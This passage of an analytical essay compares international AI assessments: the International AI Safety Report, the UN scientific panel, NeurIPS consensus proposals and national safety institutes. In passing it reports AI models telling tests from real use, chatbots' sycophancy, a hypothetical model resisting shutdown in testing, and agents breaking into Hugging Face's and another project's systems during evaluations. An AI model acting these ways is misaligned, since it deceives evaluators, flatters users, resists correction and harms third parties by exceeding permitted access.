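For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts and scenarios based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They do not choose one scenario as the official view. They want to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

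Independent authors can describe a severe outcome and say that experts dispute it, which is harder in a report that needs everyone's agreement. Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, accepts the criticism that its search for consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and can play down extreme possibilities. Experts on AI disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus text might cover least the subject on which policymakers most need guidance. Independent authors also have to decide how much space to give severe, disputed outcomes, and governments may dislike their decision.

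### Ireland's dissent and other complaints

Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, then deputy head of the country's science funding agency, was the only panel member whose dissent the interim report noted. He found its general tone "excessively negative" and thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. His complaint was about salience, and he supported the project. He had said before publication that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate, according to Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*.

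Seoighe also asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and on the use of human rights assessments before companies release a system, the lack of which he called a significant omission from the text. He stayed on the panel for the first full edition, and told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. Neither full edition's table of contents lists a section of differing views, though the procedures for the first report also allowed dissent in footnotes.

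Critics also object that the report leaves out the benefits of AI. It does so deliberately, because the 2024 procedures asked only for a review of capabilities and risks. The 2025 report acknowledged that AI usually makes people and organisations more effective, but said it did not aim to assess the benefits comprehensively. The 2026 edition includes a paragraph on benefits in its executive summary but still focuses on risks. A minister deciding whether to put AI tutors in schools could use it to learn what might go wrong, but would need another source to judge whether the tutors are worth having.

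The second edition, published in 2026, is narrower than the first, published in 2025. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the team limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. In 2024 Bengio had said that the environment and the global "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits, deserved more attention. The 2025 edition had a section on the environment and another on the divide in AI research and development, but the 2026 edition has neither. It leaves broader concerns, including human rights and fairness, to other assessments such as the UN panel's. The narrower scope may help the team study the most uncertain risks more carefully, but it takes the report further from what Ireland requested.

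Critics are also largely right that mostly rich countries took part. About two-thirds of the 30 countries that nominated panel members for the 2025 edition were high-income, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were from sub-Saharan Africa. The UK had in effect chosen the countries when it decided whom to invite to Bletchley. No new country joined for the 2026 edition.

The choice of authors matters more because the panel cannot edit the text. Almost all the 2026 authors worked in North America or Europe. The AI report's principles mention diverse backgrounds but, unlike the IPCC's rules, set no minimum number of authors from developing countries. The authors may cover poorer countries' problems well, but officials in those countries have little evidence that anyone with local experience helped choose the questions.

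The evidence is less clear on whether the UK set the procedures alone. The UK government published them three months after the summit but describes them as agreed by the chair and the expert panel (UK government, 2025). Even so, the UK chose the chair and provided most of the staff. It has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host for the report, and the staff were still at the AI Security Institute and Mila when the second edition came out. Plans for a third edition and its host are unclear.

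### The United States drops out

Officials often describe the report as having the backing of "over 30 countries and international organisations", which hides an important change, the absence of the United States from the second edition's panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries nominated panel members, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries for the second edition. The two lists are otherwise identical, and both include China.

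Bengio said that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, whose official had represented the country in 2025, did not answer questions about the decision. The officials may have disliked something in the text. They may also have been following a general policy, since the United States left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in the month before publication. The administration had already turned away from AI safety at home. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a US standards agency told partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and in June the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from its AI institute's name. These steps make a general retreat a plausible reason for not signing, but they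 do not prove it.

The report did not need any government's approval, so the refusal did not stop publication. The 2026 edition states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. In an IPCC-style session, American delegates could have fought that sentence for days or kept it out of the summary, but the authors only had to be satisfied that the evidence supported it. Supporters of independence can fairly cite this as the clearest advantage of their approach so far.

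The loss from the US withdrawal is harder to measure. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and a US official can now dismiss the report as a document the government chose not to support. But the United States had not committed itself to the findings of the 2025 edition either. No government approved that text, so European negotiators could not have held Washington to it in the way they used the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. The report lost some standing, and perhaps a channel into the US government, but it did not lose a binding agreement, because independent authorship had never produced one.

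### A scientific consensus without governments

In an October 2025 paper, Bommasani proposes leaving governments out of the process. He wants NeurIPS, the leading conference for AI research, to take charge of forming scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024, and he thinks no other body has as much power to bring AI scientists together or as strong a reputation for representing them.

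Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Forming a consensus means getting experts to work through their disagreements until they can state what they generally accept. The International AI Safety Report synthesises evidence and records agreement where it already exists. Bommasani thinks it should keep to that, because the work already takes more than a hundred people many months. He found no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy, and he thinks the government summits are too political to become one.

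He suggests three inexpensive trials. A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. For one year, NeurIPS would invite papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of conflicting evidence. It would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference. If the trials went badly, NeurIPS could drop the idea.

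Bommasani would start with technical questions that hold up policy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree on how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computation used to train a model. Some researchers support such thresholds, others think computation is a poor guide to risk, and a third group would combine it with other measures. Scientists could compare how well each measure predicts risk and how easily regulators can check it. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much to burden companies.

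Some researchers will say that their field is too divided for this. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before they reached a consensus, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. He answers those who think a scientific conference should stay out of policy by pointing out that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers.

The influence of companies is a more serious problem. NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, and Bommasani acknowledges the industry's presence in the conference's leadership and audience. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a rule that stops reviewers from judging their colleagues' papers will do less when a whole industry has an interest in the answer to a question, such as which models a law should cover.

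Bommasani credits the IPCC with winning governments' support by involving them, yet his trials give governments no role. He thinks a process that convinces AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too. Delegates ignored the 1995 biodiversity assessment even though ecologists respected it, which is a reason not to rely on that expectation. His proposal has one advantage over that assessment, because regulators already need answers to the questions he has chosen. A European official judging whether a company's tests are state of the art would have good reason to consult a list that thousands of researchers had helped to settle.

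Bommasani considers a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. He recognises that visa problems keep some researchers away from NeurIPS and suggests that they take part online. This would make the process fairer to scientists, but an official from a country with few AI researchers might still see it differently, because it would not give a say to a government or a public with no scientists at the conference.

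## The case for a panel that states appoint but do not edit

The UN panel gives governments a say, which Bommasani's plan does not, but it doesn't give them the near-veto they have in an IPCC approval session. Governments jointly choose the experts but do not edit what they write. An official in Dakar should be able to trust the report because Senegal had a vote on who wrote it and because some of the writers come from countries with similar problems, without anyone from the foreign ministry having to review the text line by line. States already accept a similar arrangement at the International Court of Justice, where they elect the judges at the UN but cannot amend the judgments.

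Governments' nominees only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel's appointees write its report, so the panel's claim to legitimacy depends mostly on how they were appointed.

### What governments can and cannot do

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. In September 2024 governments promised a panel in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

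The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. He must weigh expertise, mix disciplines, balance regions and genders, include people from countries at different levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

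Their task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They issue one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society that the same resolution created. Governments have no right to review drafts or approve the text. The Assembly also did not create a council of states like the one Morse and colleagues had proposed.

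Governments have other ways to influence the panel. The co-chairs brief the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year. The panel has no budget line of its own and relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which the UN must make public. The Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. That decision could come during the members' terms, which run until February 2029, according to Minkara. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason not to offend many governments at once, though a single angry government could not easily punish them this way.

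Governments also restricted what the panel could cover. The early June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) opened by describing the Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. The opening of the July version applied that limit to the panel's own activities, and the final text kept it. The panel's first report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. In the IPCC, a delegation that dislikes a topic has to fight over the outline or the summary. Here governments excluded the whole military domain before any expert joined the panel, so freedom from editing protects only what the mandate lets the experts discuss.

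### A bargain that left the rules unwritten

Developing countries had wanted governments to have more influence over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for their bloc, writes that the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for such influence, including the limited guidance on administration that the bloc had in mind. His account is from one side of the negotiations, and he does not give the northern governments' reasons. The outcome is closer to the North's position. Developing countries also wanted a larger role in nominations, but they obtained only a requirement that governments' candidates be given due consideration.

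The negotiators also largely agreed that they wanted to protect the panel from technology companies and from the UN itself. Some panel members nevertheless work for technology companies. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and lobby governments or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Member states therefore wanted UN staff to handle logistics and stay out of the content. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and asked instead for support from across the UN system.

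Governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and settled, in Oweke's words, for "a vague resolution out of political expediency". The vagueness helped it pass, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. But the resolution does not specify who should write the UN panel's procedures, whereas member states set those of the IPCC and IPBES. The co-chairs and vice-chairs had to work them out while the panel was writing its first report.

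### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. When the list came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not record a position.

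The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going well beyond its mandate and should not dictate AI governance. She wanted it to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop "attempting to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* adds that the United States objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the panel "as currently constituted".

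This is wrong as a description of the panel, which cannot regulate anything and may not even recommend a regulation, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. Governments that want international rules will quote the panel's findings, much as the European Union quoted the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. The timing is odd, though, because the United States had let the resolution through six months earlier without forcing a vote. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States (see the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), so it was willing to stand alone that day but did not do so over the panel.

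The vote also showed an advantage of appointing people in a personal capacity. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics expert from the University of Colorado, joined the panel despite their government's objection. When the United States stopped taking part in the International AI Safety Report, it no longer had a seat on that report's advisory panel. A government that withholds support from the UN panel cannot withdraw its scientists. However, neither Kumar nor Palmer represents the US administration, so the panel still has no channel to it.

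The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Seven come from sub-Saharan Africa, and they write the text. The AI Safety Report's advisory panel includes three countries from that region, but its members comment on the text instead of writing it. In this respect developing countries got much of what they wanted, although they had little control over who was chosen. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so the Secretary-General and the agencies that advised him made the real selection. The regional balance is also based on nationality, so a scientist who has spent a whole career at an American university still counts towards the region on his or her passport.

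### A report in three months

The panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Three staff members of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, answering to the panel on content and to the university only for administration. Although governments had wanted otherwise, the UN's digital office coordinated the secretariat, and the office's head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, was the coordinator. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN.

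The panel states that it had full discretion over the content and that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. Each member has promised, as a UN expert on mission, not to take instructions from any government. A tenured professor can keep that promise more easily than someone whose institute depends on state money, and outsiders have no good way to check whether members are keeping it.

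The report covers much more than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which left the AI divide to others. It describes how unevenly computing power is distributed among countries. By one estimate, the United States has 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The report also has a page on languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". This is the sort of evidence that supporters of wide membership expect to gain, and it bears on a decision that a health ministry in Addis Ababa faces, though nobody can show that the example is there because the panel has African members.

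The members also openly list gaps in the evidence that limited what they could conclude about jobs, productivity, environmental harm, the misuse of biology and the effectiveness of existing rules.

Although governments did not edit the panel's report, it still shows some signs of national or institutional interest. A box on open-source AI lists models from China, Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The members may have wanted to be thorough, but the same list could appear in a negotiated text. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a permanent dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. This comes close to a recommendation in favour of the panel's host, although the panel may not prescribe policy. Readers have found other apparent recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but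 UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the panel's proposed response to countries' dependence on foreign AI, and criticises it because domestic data centres may still run on Nvidia chips and American cloud services.

### What the first report lacked

The panel mentions no outside review in its account of its process. It describes the preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation would follow publication. Drafts of IPCC reports and of the AI Safety Report go to outside specialists before publication. Gill said at the launch that the realities in the report were "independently verified", according to a press release from the United Nations (2026), but this process could not support that claim. The report also shows small signs of haste. Its 386 references include several duplicates, and its disclaimer describes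 the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous.

A week after the panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to have wanted it to fail. The panel did not explain how it reached conclusions when members disagreed, although documenting disagreement is part of its job. It named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from technology) but not the amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests. It also did not explain why it gave such prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests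 of some of its best-known members.

Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether states could filter the panel's output. That worry seems weaker than the rest, because the resolution gives governments no approval role and the panel claims full discretion. States could more easily influence the choice of topics, since the panel has announced that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Accepting such tasks makes it more likely that someone will want the panel's findings, but it also gives governments a means of influence that the resolution had not spelled out.

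The missing declarations are harder to excuse. The resolution requires nominees to disclose every conflict of interest and to keep doing so after their appointment, but nothing obliges the UN to publish what they disclose. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee examine them. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that anybody softened a finding, but the panel could have responded better if it had already published its members' interests and its donors' terms.

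Tucker and colleagues propose remedies that vary widely in difficulty. Within weeks, the panel could publish its members' interests and a rule for deciding what counts as consensus. It could also set out rival views and state how confident it is in each finding, as IPCC authors do. Separating the panel from the UN's digital office and funding it from a common pool would require action by governments and the UN. Full outside review would be the most demanding, because two rounds on the IPCC's model would take longer than the panel had for the entire report. The defence that a preliminary report need not meet that standard is fair for 2026, but it will not apply to the first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

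### Does the definition of AI leave out its makers?

A different complaint concerns the text itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's description of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data". He compares it with earlier official definitions, looking at whether people appear in them as the ones who set a system's objectives and design its autonomy:

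| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, revised 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | A property that systems have |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | Absent | A property that systems have |

Salvaggio thinks the omission spreads through the report. He quotes a passage in which chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He argues that companies produced this habit by training chatbots on human ratings, which rewarded flattery, and that executives released them because engaged users are good for business. A regulator who reads the panel's version learns of the problem but not whose decision to change. He makes the same point about the artists and writers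 whose work went into the training data, and about the workers who label it. He blames the panel's search for consensus under a mandate of neutrality, and notes that the IPCC readily attributes global warming to human activity.

The best reply is that a definition settles what counts as AI, and responsibility belongs elsewhere in a document. The EU's definition does not name developers either, yet the AI Act places duties on them in other articles. The panel does identify the makers when it discusses power, reporting that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that the primary drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". Some behaviour also has to be described at the level of the system. If a developer instructs a model to allow itself to be shut down and the model resists in a laboratory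 test, the safety problem is that the company did not get the behaviour it asked for, even though it built the model.

This answers the charge that the report erases human responsibility, but not the complaint about particular sentences. The panel could have written that training on user ratings makes chatbots flatter people, which is just as neutral and more useful to a minister. The climate comparison also weakens Salvaggio's explanation, because IPCC summaries need consensus and may not prescribe policy, yet they name the cause. The panel's wording seems more likely to come from haste, or from the everyday vocabulary of machine-learning researchers, than from consensus.

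### Reception in Geneva and since

Guterres sent the report to every government on 1 July and called it a "downpayment" on what the panel had promised (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so delegations had five days to read the report, far less than the IPCC allows for a draft. A large foreign ministry could manage that, but a small one would have struggled to read beyond the executive summary. Guterres also drew a lesson for governments, "Do not wait", which the panel could not have drawn under its own mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make recommendations in Geneva because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

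The European Union gave the warmest official response. In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), EU representative Roberto Viola said the findings had already made an important contribution and that it was critical for the panel to work free of outside pressure. He also said that only "rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent, internationally validated evidence" gave policy a solid basis. The panel's report did not yet meet that standard, because no outside review of it had been published. The United States, which had voted against the panel, attended at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

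Chinese reactions were friendly. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) ended with one neutral sentence about the report. The commentary from Fudan University, which reflects the views of academics rather than the Chinese government, discussed it in much more detail. It praised the attention to the global South and to Chinese open models, and observed that rich countries and a private foundation had paid for a mechanism meant to serve everyone.

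Governments' priorities only partly matched the panel's. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN publicised the report mainly with the warning that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. Some participants at a Brookings Institution meeting later in July thought this was useful, because the report gave the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity. In Sarkki and colleagues' terms, the panel had pushed an issue that many governments had not asked for. Others at the meeting found the Geneva discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead. None of these reactions shows that the report changed any government's decisions.

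The panel faces its next test in May 2027, when it presents its next annual report at the second Dialogue in New York. Tanner and colleagues found no mandate for a later Dialogue. The meeting's co-chairs must also hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. Those talks could give delegates their first chance to cite the panel's findings against one another in a negotiation. A delegate who dislikes a finding will be able to answer, correctly, that no government agreed to it.

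## The case for dividing the work among several bodies

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a report in July, which it could hardly have done if governments had been entitled to approve the text. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, expected conflicts like this one between government approval and speed, and concluded that no single body could resolve them. Including more countries slows the work down. Covering more topics wins over more governments but makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but leaves out the newest evidence, much of which belongs to companies. They therefore wanted several bodies to share the task, much as the ozone treaty has separate panels for the science, the environmental effects and the technology.

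The paper has 24 authors, who do not all agree with every point. At least one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the paper recommends continuing.

### Two reports with different jobs

Under one proposal, the UN would produce a broad report on the benefits and risks of AI. Scientists and government delegates would write it together over several years, as in the IPCC. A separate international body would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. Without delegates involved in the writing, the academics could attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably fight over.

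Pouget and colleagues thought that two reports would also settle an argument about scope. Many countries, including China and France by their account, worry more about missing the economic benefits of AI than about its dangers. A report on advanced risks alone would frustrate these countries. But if a single report covered everything, delegates would have more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States might complain that the risks were getting too little attention.

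The links between the two reports would be limited. The UN could sign an agreement publicly requesting the narrow report each year as evidence for its own. The two bodies could send each other observers, hold joint events and share some advisers and staff. But the narrow report would not wait for the UN to finish, and nobody would press its writers to make their findings match the UN's. The UN would also need other sources on advanced AI, because states that had no part in the narrow report might otherwise reject the UN's report too. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a later summary of the plan, allows for similar efforts on other urgent subjects.

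Cash and colleagues hold that an audience must find the same information credible, salient and legitimate, which poses a difficulty for the plan. Suppose an official in Nairobi considers the UN report fair but out of date, and the narrow report current but foreign. Neither report meets all three conditions for this official, and having both does not fix that. The plan works only if the UN report adopts findings from the narrow report and they gain legitimacy in the process. In a UN cycle lasting several years, some findings would be out of date by the time they appeared in the UN report.

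Pouget and colleagues do have a precedent for influence without a formal link. The British government commissioned the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change published in 2006, and the UN drew on it widely. But its economic argument stayed relevant for years, while a finding about what AI agents can do may be out of date before the next edition.

### Choosing a host

The narrow report needed a permanent home, and Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates. The first was the network that national AI safety institutes were then forming. The second was the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The third was the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations from around the world. The paper judged them on competence, independence, robustness (whether political or commercial disputes could disrupt the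 work) and global inclusiveness:

| | Institutes' network | OECD | International Science Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Uncertain: skilled staff in the UK and US, but the institutes are young and uneven | Strong: a long record of yearly expert reports | Uncertain: little AI work so far, and it would need outside money |
| Independence | Mixed: created to check on companies, but governments fund them | Mixed: consults widely, but member governments decide by consensus | Strong: non-governmental, though funders could have some influence |
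| Robustness | Strong: a small, friendly group doing technical work | Mixed: members mostly agree, but already differ over advanced AI | Mixed: a quarrel among funders could endanger the report |
| Inclusiveness | Weak: few countries, mostly rich, and no China | Mixed: reaches beyond its members, but China is not one of them | Strong: wide membership and close ties to the UN |

The paper presents these scores as relative and preliminary, and does not choose a best candidate. Competence and independence mostly affect credibility, and inclusiveness affects legitimacy. None of the four criteria measures salience, although a host that officials already consult would have an advantage in it. The science council would probably have scored lower on salience. Its committee on Antarctic research has produced robust findings on climate change, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas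 in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

Pouget and colleagues preferred not to give the narrow report to the UN. They doubted that UN staff could match the technical knowledge of the British institute, and feared that running a negotiated report alongside the narrow one would compromise the narrow report's independence. But they added that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

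A UN body could also divide the work internally. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a structure much like that of Morse and colleagues, with working groups that would report twice a year and whenever an urgent topic came up. A council of states could add footnotes to the experts' annual report. Governments would not have to reconcile two reports under this version, but a dispute in the council could delay both the quick work and the slow work.

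### What governments built

Two reports now exist, but they differ much less than planned. Scientists write both and avoid recommending policies, and neither report is subject to government approval. The UN panel reports every year instead of every few years. None of the three candidate hosts has taken over the International AI Safety Report, which still depends on the British government.

Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a purely scientific process, partly because they thought it might dilute the material on risk. The closest existing model they described was the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve its reports. They suggest that this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries sit on it. The UN panel works on a subject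 that changes quickly and involves many economic interests, and governments have even less say over its text.

The two reports also have people in common. Bengio leads both, though at the UN he does so jointly with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report and are members of the UN panel.

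All that remained of the original plan was a division by topic, which Bengio and colleagues had partly in mind when they narrowed the 2026 safety report. The panel has been less open about how its work relates to that report. In its *FAQ*, the UN Scientific Panel on AI answers a question about duplication by saying that it fills "a specific gap that no existing body currently addresses". It contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" and does not mention the safety report, which had already appeared in two full editions under the panel's co-chair. The panel can fairly claim a wider membership and a firmer mandate, but the safety report already filled at least part of the gap it describes.

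The topics soon overlapped. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the subjects of future briefs. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about losing control of AI agents, a subject that has its own section in the safety report. That summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel released an unedited version of the brief early, as world leaders gathered in New York.

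The panel was supposed to cover the wider subjects, but its first brief was about a break-in by AI agents, which fell within the safety report's speciality. The panel had reserved the right to respond to pressing events, the break-in was certainly one, and leaders could use a brief on it immediately. But the safety report had dropped the environment as a topic in February, and the panel's July report described the evidence on the environment as a gap.

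### Institutes that test the models

Both reports review evidence that others produce. Some of it comes from AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, in some cases under voluntary agreements with the models' developers. An institute might put a model in a simulated computer network and measure how far it gets in an attack. Assessors can then compare the result with other studies and tell a minister how much confidence it deserves. The UN panel complains that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. An institute that runs its own tests can partly correct that.

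Britain opened the first institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), placed more emphasis on crime and national security, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute has had a harder time. In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give it a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its director resigned the next month after three months in office, Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to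 *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement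 and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a shift in the network's focus towards the science of testing.

Members have tested models jointly since the network began. In the first exercise, experts from Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the same tests on a Llama model from Meta and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and then AI agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a test, how to bring out a model's full abilities, and how to keep results comparable. This is useful to anyone writing an assessment, because two test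 results may differ only because the testers used different settings.

China is not a member of the network. When Pouget and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether China would create an institute. In early 2025 a group of Chinese research organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but the network still had the same ten members in mid-2026. Chinese experts take part in both reports, and China might have lost its place in the narrow report if the network had taken it over.

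### How well the institutes meet the three criteria

The national institutes' strongest claim is to credibility, because they can run tests themselves and describe exactly what they did. But they cannot publish everything. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details that could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the test questions. An assessment can use only what its writers are able to read, and Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the British-led report had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. The American center may still be doing excellent tests, but neither report can use them if the center publishes none of them.

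Political pressure can damage credibility even when the tests are sound, because people outside the government may suspect that officials chose which results to release. A different doubt arose in Britain after an Anthropic model that AISI was testing attacked a real software project in July 2026. The institute investigated the incident itself and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). It deserves credit for publishing, but readers had to rely on its inquiry into its own test.

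The institutes' work is highly salient to their own governments. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The work may be less useful to officials elsewhere. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. An English-language test of whether a model can break into a company's servers would do little to help a regulator there. The joint tests in ten languages were a start, and the panel suggests building more national and regional institutes.

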